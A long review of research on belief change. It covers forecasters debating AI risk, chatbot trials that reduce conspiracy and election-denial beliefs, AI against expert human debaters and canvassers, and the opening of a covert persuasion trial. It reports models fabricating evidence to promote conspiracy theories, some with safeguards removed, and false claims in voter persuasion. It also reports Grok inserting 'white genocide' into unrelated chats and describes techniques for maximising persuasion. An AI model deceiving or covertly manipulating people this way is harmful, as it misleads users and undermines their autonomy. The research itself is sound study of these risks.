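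Different priors explain why the groups began so far apart, and a sceptic's low prior limits how far she can expect to move. If her forecast is 0.1%, she can't consistently believe she has more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because that possibility alone would put her expected future forecast above 0.1%. But a low prior doesn't explain why the debate had so little effect. A forecaster who moves from 0.10% to 0.12% has treated everything she heard as evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The sceptics must have found the arguments weak or already taken them into account.

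The sceptics had probably already allowed for many of the arguments they heard. They came from a tournament where people had debated AI risk for months, and the Institute had picked them partly for the quality of their written reasons. The results of the tournament itself are harder to explain this way. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of its participants had never really encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, yet the superforecasters' median estimate of that risk fell.

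The best-fitting explanation is that the two sides disagreed about what counts as good evidence. This explains why the sceptics could restate arguments that did not persuade them, and why they said a demonstration would. If it is right, hearing more theory would have changed little, much as climate sceptics are rarely persuaded by a second report from scientists they distrust. Trust in people mattered too, since one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030, while the other side's very different forecasts had moved it little.

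Some other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs, possibly because they produced new evidence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% of answers described beliefs changing, 24% described no change and 41% said it was complicated. These answers are recollections. Many of the scholars had run new studies together, whereas the forecasters could not run an experiment to test their predictions for 2100.

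### What has happened since

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
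| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, while the experts' was 2030. The experts had given each of the four actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. But four related questions are a weak test, and the experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups had expected too much progress. Across all resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with how high they thought the long-run risks were.

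Faster progress should count against the sceptics' expectation that AI will need centuries to displace humans. It need not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe much, because in the 2023 project progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, and dangerous behaviour was a stronger one. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a study in July 2025 that offers similar evidence about a different risk. The study's 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI had already crossed one critical threshold that most of the experts had not expected it to reach before 2030.

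The scoring compares old forecasts with outcomes, so it cannot show whether the superforecasters have since become more worried, but asking them again would. In 2025 the Institute announced a panel to track experts' predictions of AI progress over time, though it would show whether they had changed their minds about catastrophe only if it included questions about catastrophe. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

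## AI conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

Short conversations with a chatbot have produced large falls in belief in conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. In the first trial, the fall lasted at least two months. Psychologists have often treated believers as the standard example of people who resist evidence, since a theory can give them certainty or a sense of belonging, and they can take any denial as part of the cover-up. If there were a low ceiling on how far strong beliefs can be changed, these conversations should have had little effect.

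Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because they used generic arguments. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons. The researchers therefore asked each participant to describe a theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the answer in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The study did not count anyone below 50 as a believer. The researchers then gave the model the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to talk them out of the belief. The person and the model exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group talked with the same model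 about health care, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

In the first experiment, with 774 believers, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group were below the midpoint of the confidence scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers asked participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that their confidence had barely changed since the conversation. The effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that the 14% who didn't return had gone back to their original belief. Op-eds, by comparison, lose at least half of their effect in ten days. The elaboration likelihood model would predict such persistence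 if participants had thought hard about the arguments.

The two effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.08 SD for deep canvassing. Points are a safer measure here because the SD is small among people who all start above 50, which inflates effects expressed in SDs.

### Evidence, tone and source

A chatbot that argues with a believer is also patient and polite, and it may seem neutral. To find out which of these features mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed them one at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points after their standard conversation, 11.6 when they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, 11.9 when they presented the conversation as a debate, 13.8 when they had the model write about half as much, and 9.1 when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. None of the four variations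 differed clearly from the standard version. But belief fell by only 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

Each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, so tone or apparent neutrality might still have a smaller effect. The warning does provide some evidence against another concern, that participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers. If many had, telling them the purpose should have made the ratings fall further.

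In a second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, the conversation lowered belief by about 13 points more than a control conversation did. A single tailored message achieved roughly 79% of that reduction (58% to 101%). Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a back-and-forth, though the model still needs information about what the person believes and why.

Esther Boissin and colleagues tested more directly whether the perceived source matters, as Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Under either label, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points, and belief in other doubtful ideas, such as unconventional theories of disease, fell by about 6. However, only 45% of the "expert" group later described their partner as human. Both labels also imply a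 reasonably competent source, so the trial provides little evidence about sources that people actively distrust.

In three pooled experiments by Costello and colleagues, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of persuasion, but people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. Similarly, warning people about political bias in chatbots weakened persuasion without eliminating it.

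Chatbots can lower belief in conspiracy theories even when there is little evidence to give, although they should struggle then if evidence is the main reason they persuade people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the chatbot lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk one. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fact sheet about the event, so facts seem to work best when they address a person's own reasons for believing.

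These beliefs were only days old, yet they moved about half as far as beliefs that people may have held for years, which is hard to explain if age is what protects a belief. A shortage of evidence is a more plausible explanation, though only a partial one. After the Trump shooting, when investigators had released almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution. But more was known about Kirk's killer, and the effect there was hardly larger.

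The researchers also tested whether the conversations changed how people interpreted later events. Two months after the first Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near him. People who had earlier argued with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4), although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower a month later. These results are weak evidence that arguing about one theory makes people more sceptical of later ones.

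### Whether the strongest believers moved

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, report two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Chatbots lowered participants' confidence in those claims, with the largest drops among the strongest deniers. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot tailored its case to participants' information or to their values.

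Extreme believers have more room to fall on the scale, and regression to the mean also lowers their ratings, so that last result may not overturn the usual view of strong beliefs. In the first 2024 experiment, control participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, and their belief in the ones they had endorsed fell by 3.3 points without any argument against them. To rule out this drift, researchers have to compare strong believers in the treatment group with equally strong believers in the control group.

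Comparisons of that kind give more modest results. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the effect did not clearly depend on initial confidence. In the Kirk experiment, people who began 10 points higher fell by about 1.6 points more. The control group in *Just the Facts* fell by an average of only 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 in the treatment group, so drift explains little of the overall effect. High confidence, at least, does not seem to make these beliefs harder to change.

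This is hard to explain with a simple Bayesian account, in which the same evidence should move someone at 95 much less than someone at 60. Either the most confident believers find the evidence much stronger, or they don't mean by 95 what a careful forecaster would. The second explanation seems more likely. Like the people who endorsed McGuire's truisms, they may never have had to defend their view.

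Lack of practice with counterarguments can't be the full explanation either. Costello and colleagues asked people whether they had heard many arguments against their theory and had discussed it with people who disagreed. Those who had were no harder to persuade. People who said the counterarguments they had heard were weak did change their beliefs less, perhaps because they held those beliefs more firmly or because they remembered bad arguments better.

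The contrast with the AI-risk forecasters is smaller when expressed in likelihood ratios. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, believers' ratings fell on average from 80.5 to 65.9, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 1.2 for the sceptical forecasters. The believers still moved further, and in minutes instead of weeks. They were also arguing about past events, with plenty of evidence to check, while the forecasters were arguing about the year 2100.

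### Importance and identity

Attitude strength includes importance as well as confidence, and the conversations had less effect on people who cared most about their theory. In the 2024 trials, belief fell by 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4) among people who called their theory extremely important to their beliefs. In the later experiment with GPT-5.2, the effect was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory very important and 14.7 among everyone else, though that difference could be chance. The effect may also be smaller for people whose friends and family agree with them. The quarter of participants with the most such agreement moved by 7.3 points, but the trend across all participants was too uncertain to establish that these ties reduce persuasion.

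These estimates are imprecise, but they agree in direction. They suggest that one conversation typically moves a strongly held conspiracy belief by roughly 6 to 10 points, compared with 12 to 17 for conspiracy beliefs in general.

An average of 6 points can also include many people who did not move at all. Brown, Wardle and Scales combined a statistical analysis of the transcripts of the 2024 conversations with a close reading of what participants wrote. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reports that resistance was central among the people most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible because it trusted official sources or took whatever it had read as true. Others said liberals had programmed it, and one participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

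Wardle and her coauthors worry that such conversations may have strengthened some beliefs. The transcripts can't establish whether this happened, because they don't show what an angry participant would have believed without the conversation. Other experiments have rarely found that attempts to persuade people strengthen their beliefs. The transcripts help explain why people are persuaded less when a belief is more important to them. Some people resist because of their view of the speaker, and more facts from the same speaker may not help.

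The chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions and reflective listening. The *Just the Facts* experiments count against the idea that these techniques persuaded people, since most of the effect remained when the chatbot sent a single message without any listening, but not when the evidence was removed.

The typical participant neither gave up their conspiracy theory nor stopped seeing the world as believers do. Participants who talked to GPT-5.2 still had an average confidence of 65.9 afterward, on the "true" side of the scale, and about 77% of those who had started above the midpoint had not crossed it. In the first 2024 experiment, average belief in the 15 other conspiracy theories fell by only 3 points. In the second, people became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but their intention to join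 protests in support of it, already low, did not clearly change.

The best test of whether AI can weaken a belief linked to identity is *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a trial by Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues that the Anti-Defamation League supported. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some argued about their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home with it, and some only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Arguing with Claude reduced belief substantially compared with the other two conditions. It also made people who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews more favourable. However, participants had only endorsed a claim in a survey, which is very different from belonging to a movement built around it.

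### Who agrees to talk

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested people active in conspiracy groups, and they doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Their participants were mostly paid American survey-takers, who had to write coherent answers before they could start. In Boissin's trial, more than 8,000 people began the survey and 955 took part in the experiment. Many of the others may have had no suitable belief to discuss. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, for example, 1,828 of 3,988 recruits named no conspiracy theory they believed.

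Screening people before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison with the control group, but it limits who the result applies to. Dropout during the conversation is a greater concern because it can bias that comparison. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Assuming that none of the dropouts changed their minds reduced the effect only slightly, to 12.5 points.

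The loss of participants would be larger outside a survey, where nobody has to start a conversation. In the eight-week covert trial by Velez and colleagues, only 44% of the people assigned to persuasion ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. Conspiracy believers who distrust AI companies might well be even harder to reach.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In all these trials, the chatbot argued for what the evidence supports. If evidence is what persuades people, a model arguing for a falsehood might be at a disadvantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

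The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, including one whose safeguards the researchers had removed. In the fourth, the researchers compared four leading models of the time and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. In the table, a positive number means belief moved in the direction the researchers told the model to argue.

| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
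|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | — | 3.6% |

Without a requirement to be accurate, most models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as they could lower it. This is a problem for Mercier's view that listeners filter out bad arguments. Participants could not easily check facts during the conversation, and they rated GPT-4o's arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than its arguments against one, perhaps because they already half believed the theory.

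Models that lied more were not obviously more persuasive, though. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief by more. With so few models, this could have many other causes. But even GPT-4o under instructions to be accurate raised belief somewhat. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless, which fact-checkers would miss if they examined one claim at a time.

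The accuracy requirement worked partly by stopping GPT-4o from arguing for the theory it had been assigned. This happened in about 15% of conversations, and the model often argued against the theory once it began citing facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version. Even without an accuracy requirement, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where the researchers had told it to argue in favour, which explains the negative number in the table. A developer can therefore make a model much less useful for promoting conspiracy theories, although the other three developers' models complied in at least 88% of cases.

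Costello and colleagues also tested whether correction could reverse the new beliefs. After the conversations with the unrestricted GPT-4o, they told participants that the model had misled them and had another copy rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversations. So newly acquired false beliefs are easy to reverse, at least when the correction is immediate and people learn that the source misled them. Most people misled outside an experiment would get no such correction, and a belief held for months might be harder to reverse.

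Since these participants began close to 50, the experiments show how far AI can move undecided people. They don't show whether a model could talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory, which would be the counterpart of the trials with believers. Large changes may be easier to produce when arguing for the truth. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, and 7% when it argued in favour.

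Truth had a clearer advantage in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. People may worry that spreading something that turns out to be false would hurt their reputation. If so, a chatbot could privately persuade many people of a conspiracy theory without getting them to pass it on.

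## AI persuasion on political issues, compared with expert humans

Researchers have compared dozens of AI models on how well they persuade people on ordinary political issues, trained some specifically to persuade, and compared models with human debaters and canvassers. If there is a limit to how much a single conversation can change people's views, these trials should show it, because improvements in the persuader would eventually stop producing larger changes.

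### Bigger models

The usual evidence that persuasiveness levels off as models get larger is a trial, published in *PNAS* in 2025, in which 24 models wrote short messages. The researchers expected even larger models to be only slightly more persuasive, because the largest in the trial already wrote coherent, on-topic messages.

Conversation demands more than coherence, and larger models continued to be more persuasive in it. For their 2025 *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added 1.6 points on a 0–100 agreement scale (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). They estimated the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points, so on this trend a model trained with 100 times as much computation would reach about 14, which is a small gain for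 that much computation but not a plateau.

The trend was clearest among open models, which anyone can download and which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, though the two are thought to be equally large. GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, moved them by 10.5. What developers do to a model after its initial training therefore seems to matter more than its size.

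### Training and prompting a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They built a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's view. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one to send. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it. It raised one model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points to the 9.8 that commercial models achieved without it.

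The researchers suspect that the gain for commercial models was small because these models' draft replies were too similar, which left the reward model with little to choose from. If so, the small gain may not be the start of a plateau, although it looks like one. They also think a reward model would do better if it could choose between persuasion strategies, not just between replies using the same strategy.

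The instructions given to the models mattered about as much as training. The researchers told the models to follow one of eight strategies. The best was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to imitate deep canvassing worked less well than this plain instruction. When human canvassers talked to people about immigration, however, conversations with personal stories had a detectable effect, while arguments alone did not. But a chatbot has no friends or past of its own to talk about, and the canvassers' effects were measured a week or more later, while the chatbots' were measured immediately.

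Giving the model information about the person, including their own explanation of their view, added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points. This may have helped so little because people can give their reasons during the conversation anyway.

The AI with every advantage combined moved people by an estimated 15.9 points and made 22.1 checkable factual claims per conversation. The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points and made 5.6 claims. Across the trials, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, so the additional claims could account for about 5 of the 6.5 points between the two.

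More persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims and persuaded people no better. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce dozens of claims in a few minutes runs out of well-supported ones.

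### Conversations and single messages

Whether conversation itself adds anything is less settled. In the 2025 trials, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5, but Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that their customised messages also did no better than a single basic argument.

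The amount of information might explain the disagreement. A 200-word message has room for only a few claims, while the conversations in the 2025 trials averaged seven turns. If that is the reason, a longer message should do nearly as well as a conversation. In the conspiracy trials, a single tailored message achieved roughly four-fifths of the effect of a conversation.

### Candidates in national elections

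Voters' choice of candidate is a harder test because it is often tied to party identity. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Hause Lin and colleagues, covers the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that promoted one side or the other. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the vote.

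Likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved nearly 4 points towards her on a 0–100 scale, PsyPost reports. In Canada and Poland, voters who began on the other side moved around 10 points, according to Particle News' *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, sceptics moved nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

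The effects were smallest where voters' views were probably most settled. By 2024 Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for nine years, and nearly all must have had an opinion of him, whereas ballot measures carry no party label and most people know little about them. This pattern is equally consistent with resistance from party loyalty and with Broockman and Kalla's idea that messages work when they tell people something new. Comparing countries can't show which explanation is right, because the chatbots, candidates and party systems all differed.

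Even the American effect was about four times that of a typical political advertisement, and about a third of it remained more than a month later.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, reports that chatbots were better at winning over people who opposed a candidate than at mobilising those who already supported the candidate. Of the 27 rhetorical strategies the models used, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Appeals to emotion and explicit calls to vote were less effective. The models' factual claims were often wrong, and more often when they argued for a right-wing candidate.

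### Campaign advertisements

Comparing a chatbot in one study with an advertisement in another is risky because the participants and the questions differ. Chen and colleagues therefore tested both in the same survey in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Others discussed the policy with one of four AI models. A control group watched an unrelated video.

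The video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8. On the minimum wage, the chatbots persuaded 13.6 people in every hundred to oppose an increase. The researchers estimated that a video advertisement would have persuaded 5.9. They took that figure from an earlier study and reweighted it to match the new participants, because a technical fault had left the advertisement blank.

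The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, which takes much longer to read than the video takes to watch. A campaign can learn from the result what each format can do once someone pays attention to it, but the result does not show that AI argues better than the people who made the advertisement. The video's effect was also large compared with that of the presidential advertisements in the 2016 experiments, which shifted intended votes by less than one point. Both were short videos shown within surveys. Whether people are judging a policy few think about or choosing between two famous candidates seems to matter more than whether they watch a video or talk to a chatbot.

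In these trials, telling the chatbots to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall. The information prompt that worked best in the British trials did no better than a plain one. GPT-4.1 did worse with it, with an effect of 12.7 percentage points compared with 17.1 for the plain prompt. In November 2025 the researchers ran another experiment with newer models, which brought the number of models tested to seven.

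### Debaters and canvassers

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. Newer models have been more persuasive than humans, and the trials with championship debaters were designed to test whether any human could still match them.

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who held 18,978 text conversations. Nobody told these participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders were of several kinds:

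- ordinary survey participants;
- the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament held among such participants;
- debaters with success at world championships;
- canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The experts could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and the canvassers had a week to prepare. Even so, AI converted 48% of the people who initially opposed its position, while the human groups converted between 24% and 34%. AI's average effect was 5.9 points larger than the canvassers' and 6.0 points larger than the debaters'.

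Persuaders within the same human group differed little in ability. The researchers estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so even a debater three standard deviations above average would have closed only about a third of the gap with the AI. None of the 318 persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI.

The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments. In the same experiment, they limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

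| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | — |

Coaching added 1.0 point, but the AI's lead shrank by more than that, apparently because the AI did slightly worse in the later experiment. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. So the AI argued no better per word than a well-prepared human, and its advantage came from writing five times as much almost instantly.

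The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of their own learning nearly twice as much as their sense of being understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage. Persuaders who said they had relied on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

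This is strong evidence that volume matters, though the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. It also doesn't show why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a long list might merely make the case look strong, or more claims might raise the odds of including the one argument that matters to a particular listener. If the last explanation is right, persuasion should level off once the AI has covered the main arguments, and information about the listener should help the AI find the right argument sooner. Such information hardly helped in the 2025 trials, which is some evidence against that explanation.

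Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied, and they were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. This is further evidence against Mercier's view that listeners are vigilant, at least when claims arrive faster than anyone can check them.

### Ten months later

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero, though a small effect may have remained. AI's advantage over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5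 to 2.4).

The researchers had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, but the decline is far too large to be an accident of how they analysed the data. It is also steeper than earlier follow-ups suggested, such as those in the 2025 trials, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The AI's small remaining effect suggests that some participants had really changed their minds, since people who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep giving the same answer ten months later.

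### Donations, petitions and phone calls

The fourth debater-style experiment tested whether persuasion could get people to act. It compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Asking for donations was closer to the canvassers' usual work than arguing about policy, although they were typing instead of talking to people in person. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the canvassers nor those who had talked to Claude donated detectably more or less than the control group.

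Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and signed. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking with the AI for about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, the same conversations raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations.

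The instructions that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine every strategy reached 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between a set-up's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). But with only 15 set-ups in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

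The most likely reason for the split is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. AI was therefore mainly getting people to act on a view they already held, so the large effect on signing is poor evidence that it can get people to act against a strongly held belief. Signing a petition or giving away a £1 bonus is also a very small commitment.

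Nearly all of these trials used text, but Ethan Busby and colleagues had AI callers phone about 4,300 Americans and argue with them about spending on defence or on aid to the poor (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). The callers were randomly given male- or female-sounding voices, which made no meaningful difference overall. People shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women were more open to changing their minds than men. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, adds that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. All the callers were AI, so the experiment didn't test whether AI would still be more persuasive than a human when both have to speak at a normal pace.

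### People who started out opposed

In most of these trials, the people who disagreed most at the start moved the most. In the 2025 British trials, conversations shifted initial opponents by an average of 15.2 points and all participants by 9.4. For the most persuasive combination, the estimates were 26.5 and 15.9. AI's lead over human persuaders was also wider among people who began with low agreement.

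This is probably partly because opponents had more room to move up the scale. Opponents also don't necessarily hold strong views. With 707 positions to discuss, many participants must have rated a policy low without having thought about it before.

The experiment with likely Trump voters comes closest to testing strongly held beliefs. Its effect was nearly 4 points, well below the British average for opponents. The two figures come from different countries and questions, so their ratio means little, but the conspiracy trials also found a smaller effect among people who cared most about their theory.

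### Whether the human record was a ceiling

In typed conversations about political issues, AI exceeded what had looked like a ceiling on expert human persuasion. It had looked like a ceiling because debaters and canvassers had trained in quite different ways but moved people by similar amounts, about 8 and 7 points respectively. AI moved the same kind of participant by 13.9 points, mostly by writing faster than any human can.

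Expert humans' persuasiveness is still largely untested outside typed conversation. The debaters typed 54 words every 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. A debater talking face to face could make several times as many claims, while an AI on the phone would have to slow down to be understood. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also distinguishes typical professionals from the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. Skill at debating may not make championship debaters the best at winning over a stranger.

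AI's results show no clear plateau yet. Its 13.9-point effect is larger than the 10.6 points for leading models in the 2025 trials, though the later conversations were longer and covered only ten issues. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, came with a gain of 4.2 points. If persuasion keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, another doubling would add roughly 2.6 points. But the AI already wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation. Those take seven or eight minutes to read, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Doubling the claims at the same length per claim would fill the whole conversation with reading. So the average effect of one conversation may well reach a limit set by how much people can read before it reaches any limit on how far they can be persuaded.

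AI's advantage is also much less clear for lasting change. Deep canvassers' conversations about immigration still had an effect of 0.08 SD after three to six months. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of about 25, that is 2 points, almost the same as the 1.9 points that remained of AI's effect after ten months. The comparison is rough because the topics, participants and delays all differ. Nobody has yet run the trial that would settle the question, which would compare canvassers at the door with an AI making the same case and follow up months later.

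## AI persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly every trial of AI persuasion, researchers choose a subject and pay people to discuss it. Most people open a chatbot for other reasons, such as planning a trip or drafting an email, so a company that wanted to influence their politics would have to work its argument into those conversations. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok did this clumsily, bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week trial to test a subtler attempt.

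### The eight-week trial

The researchers built a chatbot platform similar to commercial ones, with web search, voice input and a phone version. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, they paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and fact-checking political claims. Participants who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot.

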